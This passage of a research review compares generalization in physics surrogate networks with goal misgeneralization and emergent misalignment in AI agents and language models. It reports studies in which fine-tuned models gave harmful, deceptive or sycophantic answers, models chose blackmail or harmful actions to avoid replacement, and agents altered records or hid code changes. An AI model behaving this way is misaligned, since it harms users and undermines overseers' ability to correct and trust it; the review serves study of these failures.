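1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

With 10,000 tokens, the formula gives an R² of about 0.87 for 1,024 bins and 0.99 for 128. But fewer bins make the predictions coarser. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the bins with continuous coordinates.

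This caused a new problem. Over a rollout, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. The bins had limited such errors by rounding every prediction to a permitted value. As a second change, the researchers added random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target:

loss = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here rᵢ is the position at step i, each ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. Training with this noise teaches the network f to make good predictions from slightly wrong inputs. Similar practice helped the neural operators that trained on their own predictions. With a well-chosen σ, continuous coordinates were more accurate than bins for every amount of training data tested. Without the noise, they could be less accurate than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found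 that bins worked better.

Even after both changes, the network did not represent force precisely. The third change was to shorten its attention window, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's laws need only two. For a small time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

where a(t) is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third bends it toward the sun. With only two positions, a network cannot fit a curve to a long history, so it needs something equivalent to the acceleration.

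Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look inside the network for force and for the shape of the ellipse. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The table gives the R² of these estimates.

| Attention window | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The long window produced a network that in effect fits ellipses, as Kepler did, and the short window produced one that represents Newton's forces.

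Nobody has shown that the force-based network extrapolates better. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must learn the mechanism to predict well in radically new conditions, but they did not test this. In their tests, the ellipse-fitting network had smaller errors, which they attribute to its greater robustness to noise.

There is also reason to expect the short window to fail in some new conditions, because every sun in these experiments had the same mass. A planet accelerates faster around a heavier sun at the same distance, but the network cannot infer the sun's mass from two positions. It would have to apply the force it learned for the original mass, like a surrogate that predicts copper's cooling curve for a steel rod. In principle, three positions would be enough to detect the difference. The sun's mass varied in the data that Vafa and colleagues used, so a window of two would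 have been too short.

### Containing the law and using it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning, which changes a network's weights, can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. A linear probe leaves the weights unchanged. In their replication of the orbit experiment, linear probes recovered the inverse-square pattern even in out-of-distribution tests, with correlations above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation could fall to about 0.05. The fine-tuned network had discarded quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This fits the formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, three of which contain only masses.

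Fine-tuning does not always do such damage. On a simulation of turbulent gas, it recovered the energy about as well as a linear probe did (correlations of 0.81 and 0.83, respectively). It can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. On a simulated supernova that the original networks predicted badly, fine-tuning still gave apparently accurate energy estimates, presumably because the network learned to estimate energy during fine-tuning.

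The two groups' results are compatible. A probe can show that a network contains information about the force, but the researcher has to supply the true forces to find it. Vafa and colleagues found that the network largely did not use that information when it learned a new task. By analogy, finding an accurate representation of a user's wishes inside a language model would not show that those wishes guide its behaviour.

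Estimating physical quantities accurately also does not guarantee good forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained similar orbit transformers to estimate physical quantities as well as the next position. Adding angular momentum, a conserved measure of rotation, to the quantities they estimated improved the forecasts, although the network did not use its estimates when forecasting. In general, though, better estimates did not necessarily make long rollouts more reliable. The researchers also studied networks that predict the motion of pendulums from images. When learned mechanical equations generated every step, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

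### Physical laws in generated video

In 2024, OpenAI presented video generators as possible simulators of the world. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training generators from scratch on videos of simple shapes that obeyed known laws. In one task, a ball moved at constant speed. The generator received three frames and produced the rest, and software measured the ball's velocity.

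With three million training videos, the error was 0.012 for balls whose sizes and speeds were within the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measurement itself introduces. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More data and larger models reduced the error inside the range but had no consistent effect outside it.

Generators trained only on videos of fast balls tended to speed up a slow ball until it moved like the ones in training. Kang, Yue and colleagues then added mirror images of those videos, which were also physically correct, so that the training set showed balls moving in both directions. With this training set, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction right after the given frames. They call this pattern case-based generalization, because the generator imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule.

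New combinations of familiar objects were much easier. Each scene contained four of eight types of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. When the model was trained on 6 of these, human judges found 67 percent of its videos of unseen combinations physically implausible. This fell to 10 percent when it was trained on 60 combinations, with ten times as many training videos.

They also tested which attribute a generator keeps when familiar cues conflict. After training it on red balls and blue squares, they showed it the opening frames of a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the object kept its colour and changed its shape, so a blue ball became a blue square. In similar tests of other pairs, colour prevailed over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape. The conflicts were milder when sizes and speeds varied continuously instead of taking two extreme values.

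The ranking probably reflects the training loss. A change of colour alters almost every pixel of an object, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. To check this, the researchers replaced the square with a ring, whose hole must be filled to make a ball. The model then no longer always preserved colour, and turned a red ring sometimes into a red ball and sometimes into a blue ring.

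The CoinRun agent faced a similar conflict between the coin and the end of the level. If the analogy holds, the cue a system follows when two cues conflict may depend on how training measured errors, and that measure may not match the designers' priorities.

Newer generators are much larger and produce far more convincing motion. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3, asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can produce a video consistent with gravity and conservation of momentum. Such clips are hard to interpret because outsiders cannot check whether the training data contained similar scenes. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt mentioned the fall. A survey, *World Models* (2026), concludes that current generators capture regularities that go with physical behaviour but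 do not enforce the laws themselves. None of this work replaces a controlled test like the one from 2024, in which the researchers knew exactly what the training data left out.

### Equal scores, different random seeds

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the number of people that each infected person infects per day at the start, and D the average number of days that a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows as

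I(t) = I₀ e^((β − 1/D)t)

Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β or D separately. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people each early case infects. The table gives three epidemics that all start growing at 0.2 per day.

| D (days) | β (per day) | R | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
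| 5 | 0.40 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 48% |

All three match the early data equally well, but the last predicts a peak three times as high as the first. When a computer fits the model to early data, an arbitrary choice, such as the parameters' starting values, can determine which of these forecasts it produces.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, with different random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the networks' average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the average was 19.7 percent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, 24 times as large. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs could therefore differ by several points on pixelated ones.

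Underspecification explains why these networks differed from one another, but not why their average accuracy fell by 56 points. That drop reflects a weakness they shared. Testing a single network would reveal much of this weakness, but not how results vary between seeds. Seeds can also affect which goal a game-playing agent learns, so one agent's good behavior is limited evidence that another will behave well, even if both come from the same code and data.

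## What happens to learned goals and propensities in new situations?

Goal misgeneralization is easiest to see in small games, because researchers can move the rewarded object and watch where the agent goes. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer often makes it more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some kinds of training on good behavior also generalize, but many do not.

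### The coin and the wall

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right end, usually ignoring the coin.

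An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it often, because the coin tends to be on its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in their paper *CoinRun*, trained a similar agent that got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding enemies, so it probably got the coin almost entirely by accident, though its score could be mistaken for a sign that it had partly learned to seek the coin. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in their own replication, described in *Goal Misgeneralization*, the agent earned nearly the same reward.

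More varied training largely solved this problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, agents went for it much more reliably in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere. Moving the coin works like adding a residual point after the training window in the cooling-rod example, because both directly penalize the wrong continuation. How much variety is enough depends on the game. In a maze game where the cheese was originally always in the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until training spread the cheese over quite a large region.

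"Run to the right" and "reach the wall" both describe what the CoinRun agent did. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. Their training method uses two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. But the actor kept the agent running through the wall all 114 times it got that far. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin, so using the critic to predict the agent's behaviour would have given the wrong answer.

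The agent may not have detected the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained a second network to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When this network received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges. The researchers suggest that the features contain no information about the coin. This evidence is indirect, because the second network may have failed to use information that the features do contain. If the researchers are right, the agent could not tell where the coin was, so it never chose the wall over the coin.

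### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent always received it for reaching the coin. Shah and colleagues collected similar cases. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, earning points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went first, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included the points it was losing. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence.

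A system can also bring about the new situation itself. In another game, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Shah and colleagues trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. By destroying the monsters, it had moved itself outside the training distribution, much as a surrogate's errors do in a long rollout. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps learned to switch to apples once the monsters were gone.

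Shah and colleagues also show the problem in a program without a neural network. An assistant learns to book flights from two examples of a user's choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so every feature counts against a flight. The assistant finds the weights 1, −5 and 2, which fit both examples as well as the true weights do. The first three rows of the table show one of those examples, and the last two show a new choice added for illustration.

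| Flight | User's true score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Example: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 (best) | 9 (best) |
| Example: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Example: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New: cost 4, non-stop, day | −4 (best) | 4 |
| New: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 (best) |

In both examples, the user accepted a night flight and a higher price to avoid a stop. The assistant correctly inferred that the user dislikes stops, but wrongly inferred that the user prefers night flights and higher prices, so it books the expensive night flight.

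Neither group's definition of goal misgeneralization requires a goal represented inside the system. Shah and colleagues ask whether the behaviour in the new situation amounts to doing some other task well, and whether a little further training would be enough for the intended one. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward R, and the other as following a fixed rule d for reacting to what is in front of it:

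p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η(R) and η(d) are the prior probabilities of each reward and each rule. If the reward is low but p_agent is larger, the agent has misgeneralized its goal. The researchers tested this calculation on artificial paths through a small grid. A path that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7 percent for the path of an agent that had memorized one route and otherwise wandered. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger worlds. Both definitions describe only behaviour.

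With language models, it can be unclear whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had mostly trained on innocent questions, where an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

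### Colour, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found this description misleading.

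An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either of those channels. A pure green line looks exactly like a yellow one in the green channel but doesn't appear in the red channel, where only a yellow gem would stand out. When 100 agents were offered a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others chose the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels.

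Against a black background, the agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's preference between these lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often agents chose a yellow gem over a red line. The apparent preference for colour or shape therefore depended largely on which colour channel an agent arbitrarily favoured, although much of the variation remains unexplained.

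In a further test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, a researcher who trains 50 has about a 9 percent chance of seeing it. Repeating the experiment with the largest language models would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how common such outliers are among them.

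### Searching for the situations that matter

Ordinary training maximizes average reward, which gives rare situations little weight. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved that this leaves room for a wrong goal and that a different objective does not. Their alternative is based on regret:

regret = best possible expected reward − expected reward obtained

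Suppose the intended goal is to reach the cheese, the proxy is to reach the corner, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In most levels the cheese is in the corner, so an agent that pursues the proxy does as well as possible. In distinguishing levels, it can lose more than some amount C. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. In practice, training falls short of the best possible result by a small amount, at most ε.

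The first theorem covers ordinary training. If α is no larger than ε, some agent counts as successfully trained even though it pursues the proxy perfectly, and after deployment it falls short of the best possible average by more than βC. It counts as trained because it loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.72 after deployment. The theorem shows that such an agent exists, but whether training finds it depends on inductive bias.

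The second theorem covers training that minimizes the agent's regret on levels chosen by an adversary to maximize it. An ideal agent can see which level it is in, so it has zero regret in every level. An agent within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε in every level, so its average reward after deployment is within ε of the best possible, however common the distinguishing levels become.

The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate, and it holds only if the reward is correct in all of them. A game designer can often meet both conditions, but the developer of a general-purpose language model cannot list every situation the model will face and may have no reliable reward for the strangest ones.

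In experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be distinguishing in two games and 1 percent in a third. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 percent, and some with less. But current methods only approximate what the theorem assumes. They have to estimate the best possible reward in each level, and in a game with keys and chests, one method's estimates were so poor that it did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels, unless the adversary could create some by editing other levels.

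### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, only on examples of insecure code. The model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, told users to electrocute themselves and called for the end of humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. Emergent misalignment therefore depended on the apparent reason for writing the insecure code as well as on the code itself.

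Later researchers produced the effect by training models on bad advice, which gives more coherent results than training on code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside those fields 27, 35 and 27 percent of the time, respectively. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0 to 41 percent after training on risky financial advice.

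Such rates are hard to compare, because they depend on the questions, the model that grades the answers and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore put eight models through the same tests after fine-tuning each on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items and left out any item from the same field as the training data. Each change is a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

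shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For example, a rise from 60 to 80 percent is a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. The last column gives the change in percentage points on ordinary tests of ability.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.44 | −6.7 |
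| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.22 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.12 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.01 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.01 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. The models trained on good answers changed very little, so the bad answers must have caused most of the effect. Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's high score, but it cannot explain the shifts in models that did not get worse at ordinary tasks.

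The models differed widely, with no clear relation to size. The two newest changed least. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed little because the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each combination of model and dataset also had only one random seed, which is a serious limitation given how much seeds mattered in the maze.

The type of misbehaviour also varied. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on eight questions from the original research. In 68 percent of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of zero on those questions but increased discriminatory answers by 0.18, so a model can pass the standard test even when its behaviour has changed.

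These are changes in propensity. They do not show that the models acquired a goal in the sense that the CoinRun agent had one, because answers to separate questions do not reveal an outcome that a model consistently brings about. The models' varied profiles also make it less likely that they all learned the same hidden aim.

Some of the evidence is also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

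### Why the broad solution wins

Giving bad advice only about medicine would fit the training data just as well as giving bad advice about everything, so which one a model learns depends on its inductive bias.

Researchers disagree about what that bias is, though their explanations can overlap. One is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, and training on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate malicious ones. Another is that the model responds to the intent that the examples imply, which fits the educational-code control. A third is that fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training.

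Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the answer in the training process. They compared the efficiency and stability of the broad solution with those of a narrow one. Efficiency is how much a change of a given size reduces the training loss, and stability is how well the solution withstands small disturbances. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is much easier to reach by both measures.

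A toy model shows how efficiency can favour the broad solution. Suppose a network's tendency to give a harmful answer is a + b·m, where a applies to every question, b applies only to medical ones, and m is how strongly the network registers that a question is medical. Let m be 0.5 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and suppose fitting the training data requires a tendency of 2 on medical questions.

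| Solution | a | b | Size of change (a² + b²) | Tendency on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| Fully broad | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Smallest change | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

All three solutions fit the medical data perfectly. A training method biased toward small changes finds the last one, which carries 80 percent of the harmful tendency over to other subjects. Training on good answers to non-medical questions as well would force a to be zero and leave only the narrow solution. A real network is far more complicated, but in this example a broad effect arises without a malicious character or a hidden goal.

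Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could reach a narrower solution. They found that models usually became more misaligned as their loss on the narrow data fell. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* then reports that none of 29 learning-rate schedules, tested on one model and one dataset, led to clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This supports the idea that the broad solution is easier for training to find, though other methods might still find narrow ones.

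They also trained models on real chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but so did training on the most upvoted ones, to a lesser degree. Malicious intent in the data can't easily explain this result, and the erosion of safety training explains it better. The result also contrasts with the nearly harmless controls that Domingues and colleagues used, perhaps because popular forum answers differ in style from the answers these models normally give.

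The broad solution can be found in a model's internal activity. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Soligo and colleagues compared the internal activity of a misaligned model with that of the original and took the average difference as a single direction. When they added this direction to the original model, up to 50 percent of its answers became misaligned, and when they removed it from the misaligned model, the misbehaviour stopped. The direction therefore controls the behaviour, but it could do so by changing the model's tone, character or willingness to refuse, so it is not evidence of a goal.

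When researchers pushed the fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, its score on an honesty test rose from 46 percent to between 75 and 79 percent, well above the original model's 56 percent. But it still gave misaligned answers 21 to 24 percent of the time, so training on the financial advice had changed more than the model's honesty.

### When good training spreads

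If a few thousand bad answers can change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions, good answers might do the same. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that placed it in fictional dilemmas, even though advising someone else is a different task from acting. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why.

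Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who had looked only at the test would have thought the training worked. Langosco and colleagues also tested their improved CoinRun agents on the same kind of level they had added to training. Their result shows that the agents learned to find moved coins, but not what the agents would do if something else about the game changed.

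The difference may arise because a model can fit cases like the test with a rule about that type of case, whereas advice and reasons cover many situations and are easier to fit with a general change. This explanation would match the finding that broad solutions are often the efficient ones, but it is an inference from separate experiments. The improvement on unfamiliar dilemmas is good evidence that a propensity carried over, but it does not establish what the model was aiming at, since a model with different aims could give the same answers.

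Good results like these are not typical. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence of emergent misalignment, where narrow training has effects that are too broad, because the two bodies of evidence come from different models, training methods and tests. A fair comparison would train the same model on equally narrow sets of good and bad answers, starting from a point where its behaviour had as much room to improve as to get worse. Most of the models in the misalignment experiments already behaved well on most questions, so bad training had much more room to show an effect.

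## Which lessons from physics carry over to learned goals?

Most of the lessons from neural surrogates also hold in experiments on goals and propensities. Good scores in familiar conditions don't reliably predict behaviour in new ones, training on a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, and varied training tends to help more than extra training of the same kind. The parallel is weakest for spectral bias, because there is no agreed way to measure how simple a goal is.

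Very little published work compares the two fields directly, and no experiment seems to have tested both kinds of system together. The closest link is in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on language models that learn from flawed feedback. It cites the spectral bias experiments by Rahaman and colleagues as one reason to hope that models will learn what their trainers meant despite the trainers' mistakes. Any wider comparison has to rely on separate experiments and on assumptions about how AI systems learn to behave.

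### Good scores on familiar tests

When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data, its scores on ordinary weather hardly changed. The usual tests of AI behaviour can likewise fail to show differences between models if those tests resemble training more closely than real use does, and if models with equal scores can still behave differently outside the tests.

Both conditions held for two Claude models that Kutasov and colleagues discuss in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one of their tests, a model learns that a company is about to replace it and can use blackmail to prevent this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios much like the test, almost never chose blackmail, and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, even without that training. In situations very different from those scenarios, however, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The models differed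 in other ways too, so the training scenarios may not be the whole reason, but the difference was not visible in their blackmail scores. Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found AI agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, using a large set of alignment tests, which measure behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and cheating on tasks. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.11. Chance alone would give at most 0.03, so the tests have something in common, but a model's rank on one test is a poor predictor of its rank on another. Surrogates may be easier to rank, since first-frame errors in the tests by Chu and colleagues predicted errors over ten frames fairly well.

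*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) cites contrary evidence from John Miller and colleagues, who found that performance in training strongly predicts performance on fairly different test data across many tasks and architectures. That finding is about ability. A network that is good at recognizing objects can usually also recognize them in unusual photographs, but a more helpful model is not necessarily more honest.

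### Correct objectives

A PINN no longer uses its equation after training. An AI system is in the same position if its reward covers only a sample of situations and is not used after training. This is true of the CoinRun agents and usually of language models.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the opposite belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption: that training produces a model that satisfies its objective. They split the gap between a trained model and an ideal one into three parts:

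total error = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error

Optimization error arises because training stops short of the best fit to the training data, estimation error because the data are only a sample of the situations that matter, and approximation error because no setting of the network's weights gives the ideal model.

Physics experiments can separate these errors. The PINNs that failed on the convection equation were large enough to represent the solution, but training got stuck, which is an optimization error. The Burgers network fitted its training window well and failed at later times, so its error was mainly estimation error. CoinRun resembles the Burgers case, because the agent was very good at the levels it trained on, and in those levels the coin was always at the wall.

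Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need to limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI, because enough optimization could make even a small gap disastrous. The surrogate results do not support a conclusion that strong. A PINN with a 0.3 percent error also fails to satisfy its objective exactly, but it is still useful. The harm an error does depends on where it occurs and what follows from it.

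A network can also contain a rule without using it. The orbit network contained information about force but made little use of it on a new task. The evidence from language models is somewhat more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, and the models that could recall more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and chose blackmail less often. But the models still described Claude's beliefs differently from the beliefs they called their own, so knowing the rules did not always mean acting on them.

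### Similar data and varied data

Adding residual points before time 0.5 did not improve a physics-informed neural network's predictions after that time, but training on several related equations did. Applying this lesson to learned goals assumes that similar examples are all consistent with the same alternative goals, while varied examples rule some of them out.

In the best test, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it took a harmful action in fictional dilemmas where one was available.

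| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, harmful action declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least, yet training on it matched the best result with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Variety was only part of the cause. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, harmful actions rose to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the model's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when they added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat scenarios, even though the model never needed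 the tools.

Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, by 9 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the decline was significant on 3. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on coding tasks.

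The health result goes against the lesson from surrogates. Training a network on copper rods would not teach it how steel cools, but rewarding a model for honest answers about medicine changed its behaviour in other subjects too. This is likely because the model already had a general notion of honesty from its pretraining, and the rewards strengthened that notion. Emergent misalignment may spread in the same way.

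Korbak and colleagues report a less favourable result in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, then trained both on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the first copy behaved better, as expected. On most chat tests the two behaved about the same, and on tests of autonomous agents neither differed clearly from a model that had seen no such documents.

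This fading with distance resembles the way a surrogate loses accuracy outside its training range. It also conflicts with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who used stories and documents about good AI behaviour to reduce blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. The studies used different documents, models and later training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Broad pretraining on physical systems had similarly mixed effects.

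### Earlier training and the choice between solutions

When several solutions fit the training data, a surrogate's design and random seed help determine which one it learns. Agents in the coloured-maze experiments also differed by seed. A language model's earlier training is another source of inductive bias when it learns from new examples.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models trained on the same conversations can generalize differently if they first learn different reasons for the same preference. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents explaining why an AI system would prefer, for example, cream cheese to Brie. For the first copy, the reason was that the system valued affordable things, and for the second, that it valued American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first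 tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The cheese conversations were consistent with both values, just as four data points fit a straight line and many curves. Someone who read only those conversations could not have predicted the difference. The conversations still mattered, because models trained on the documents alone generalized less well.

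The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification that explained why a model should not harm others to protect itself, and trained two Qwen models on documents about it and then on short example conversations. In tests that threatened the models with replacement, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Training only on example conversations with written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. But with up to 80,000 examples, this simpler method matched the full method on the second model, so enough examples can sometimes make up for the missing explanation.

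### What would make a goal simple?

Spectral bias has a precise meaning for a surrogate because its output varies over position and time. A language model's input is text, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two requests, so "slowly varying behaviour" has no clear meaning for it.

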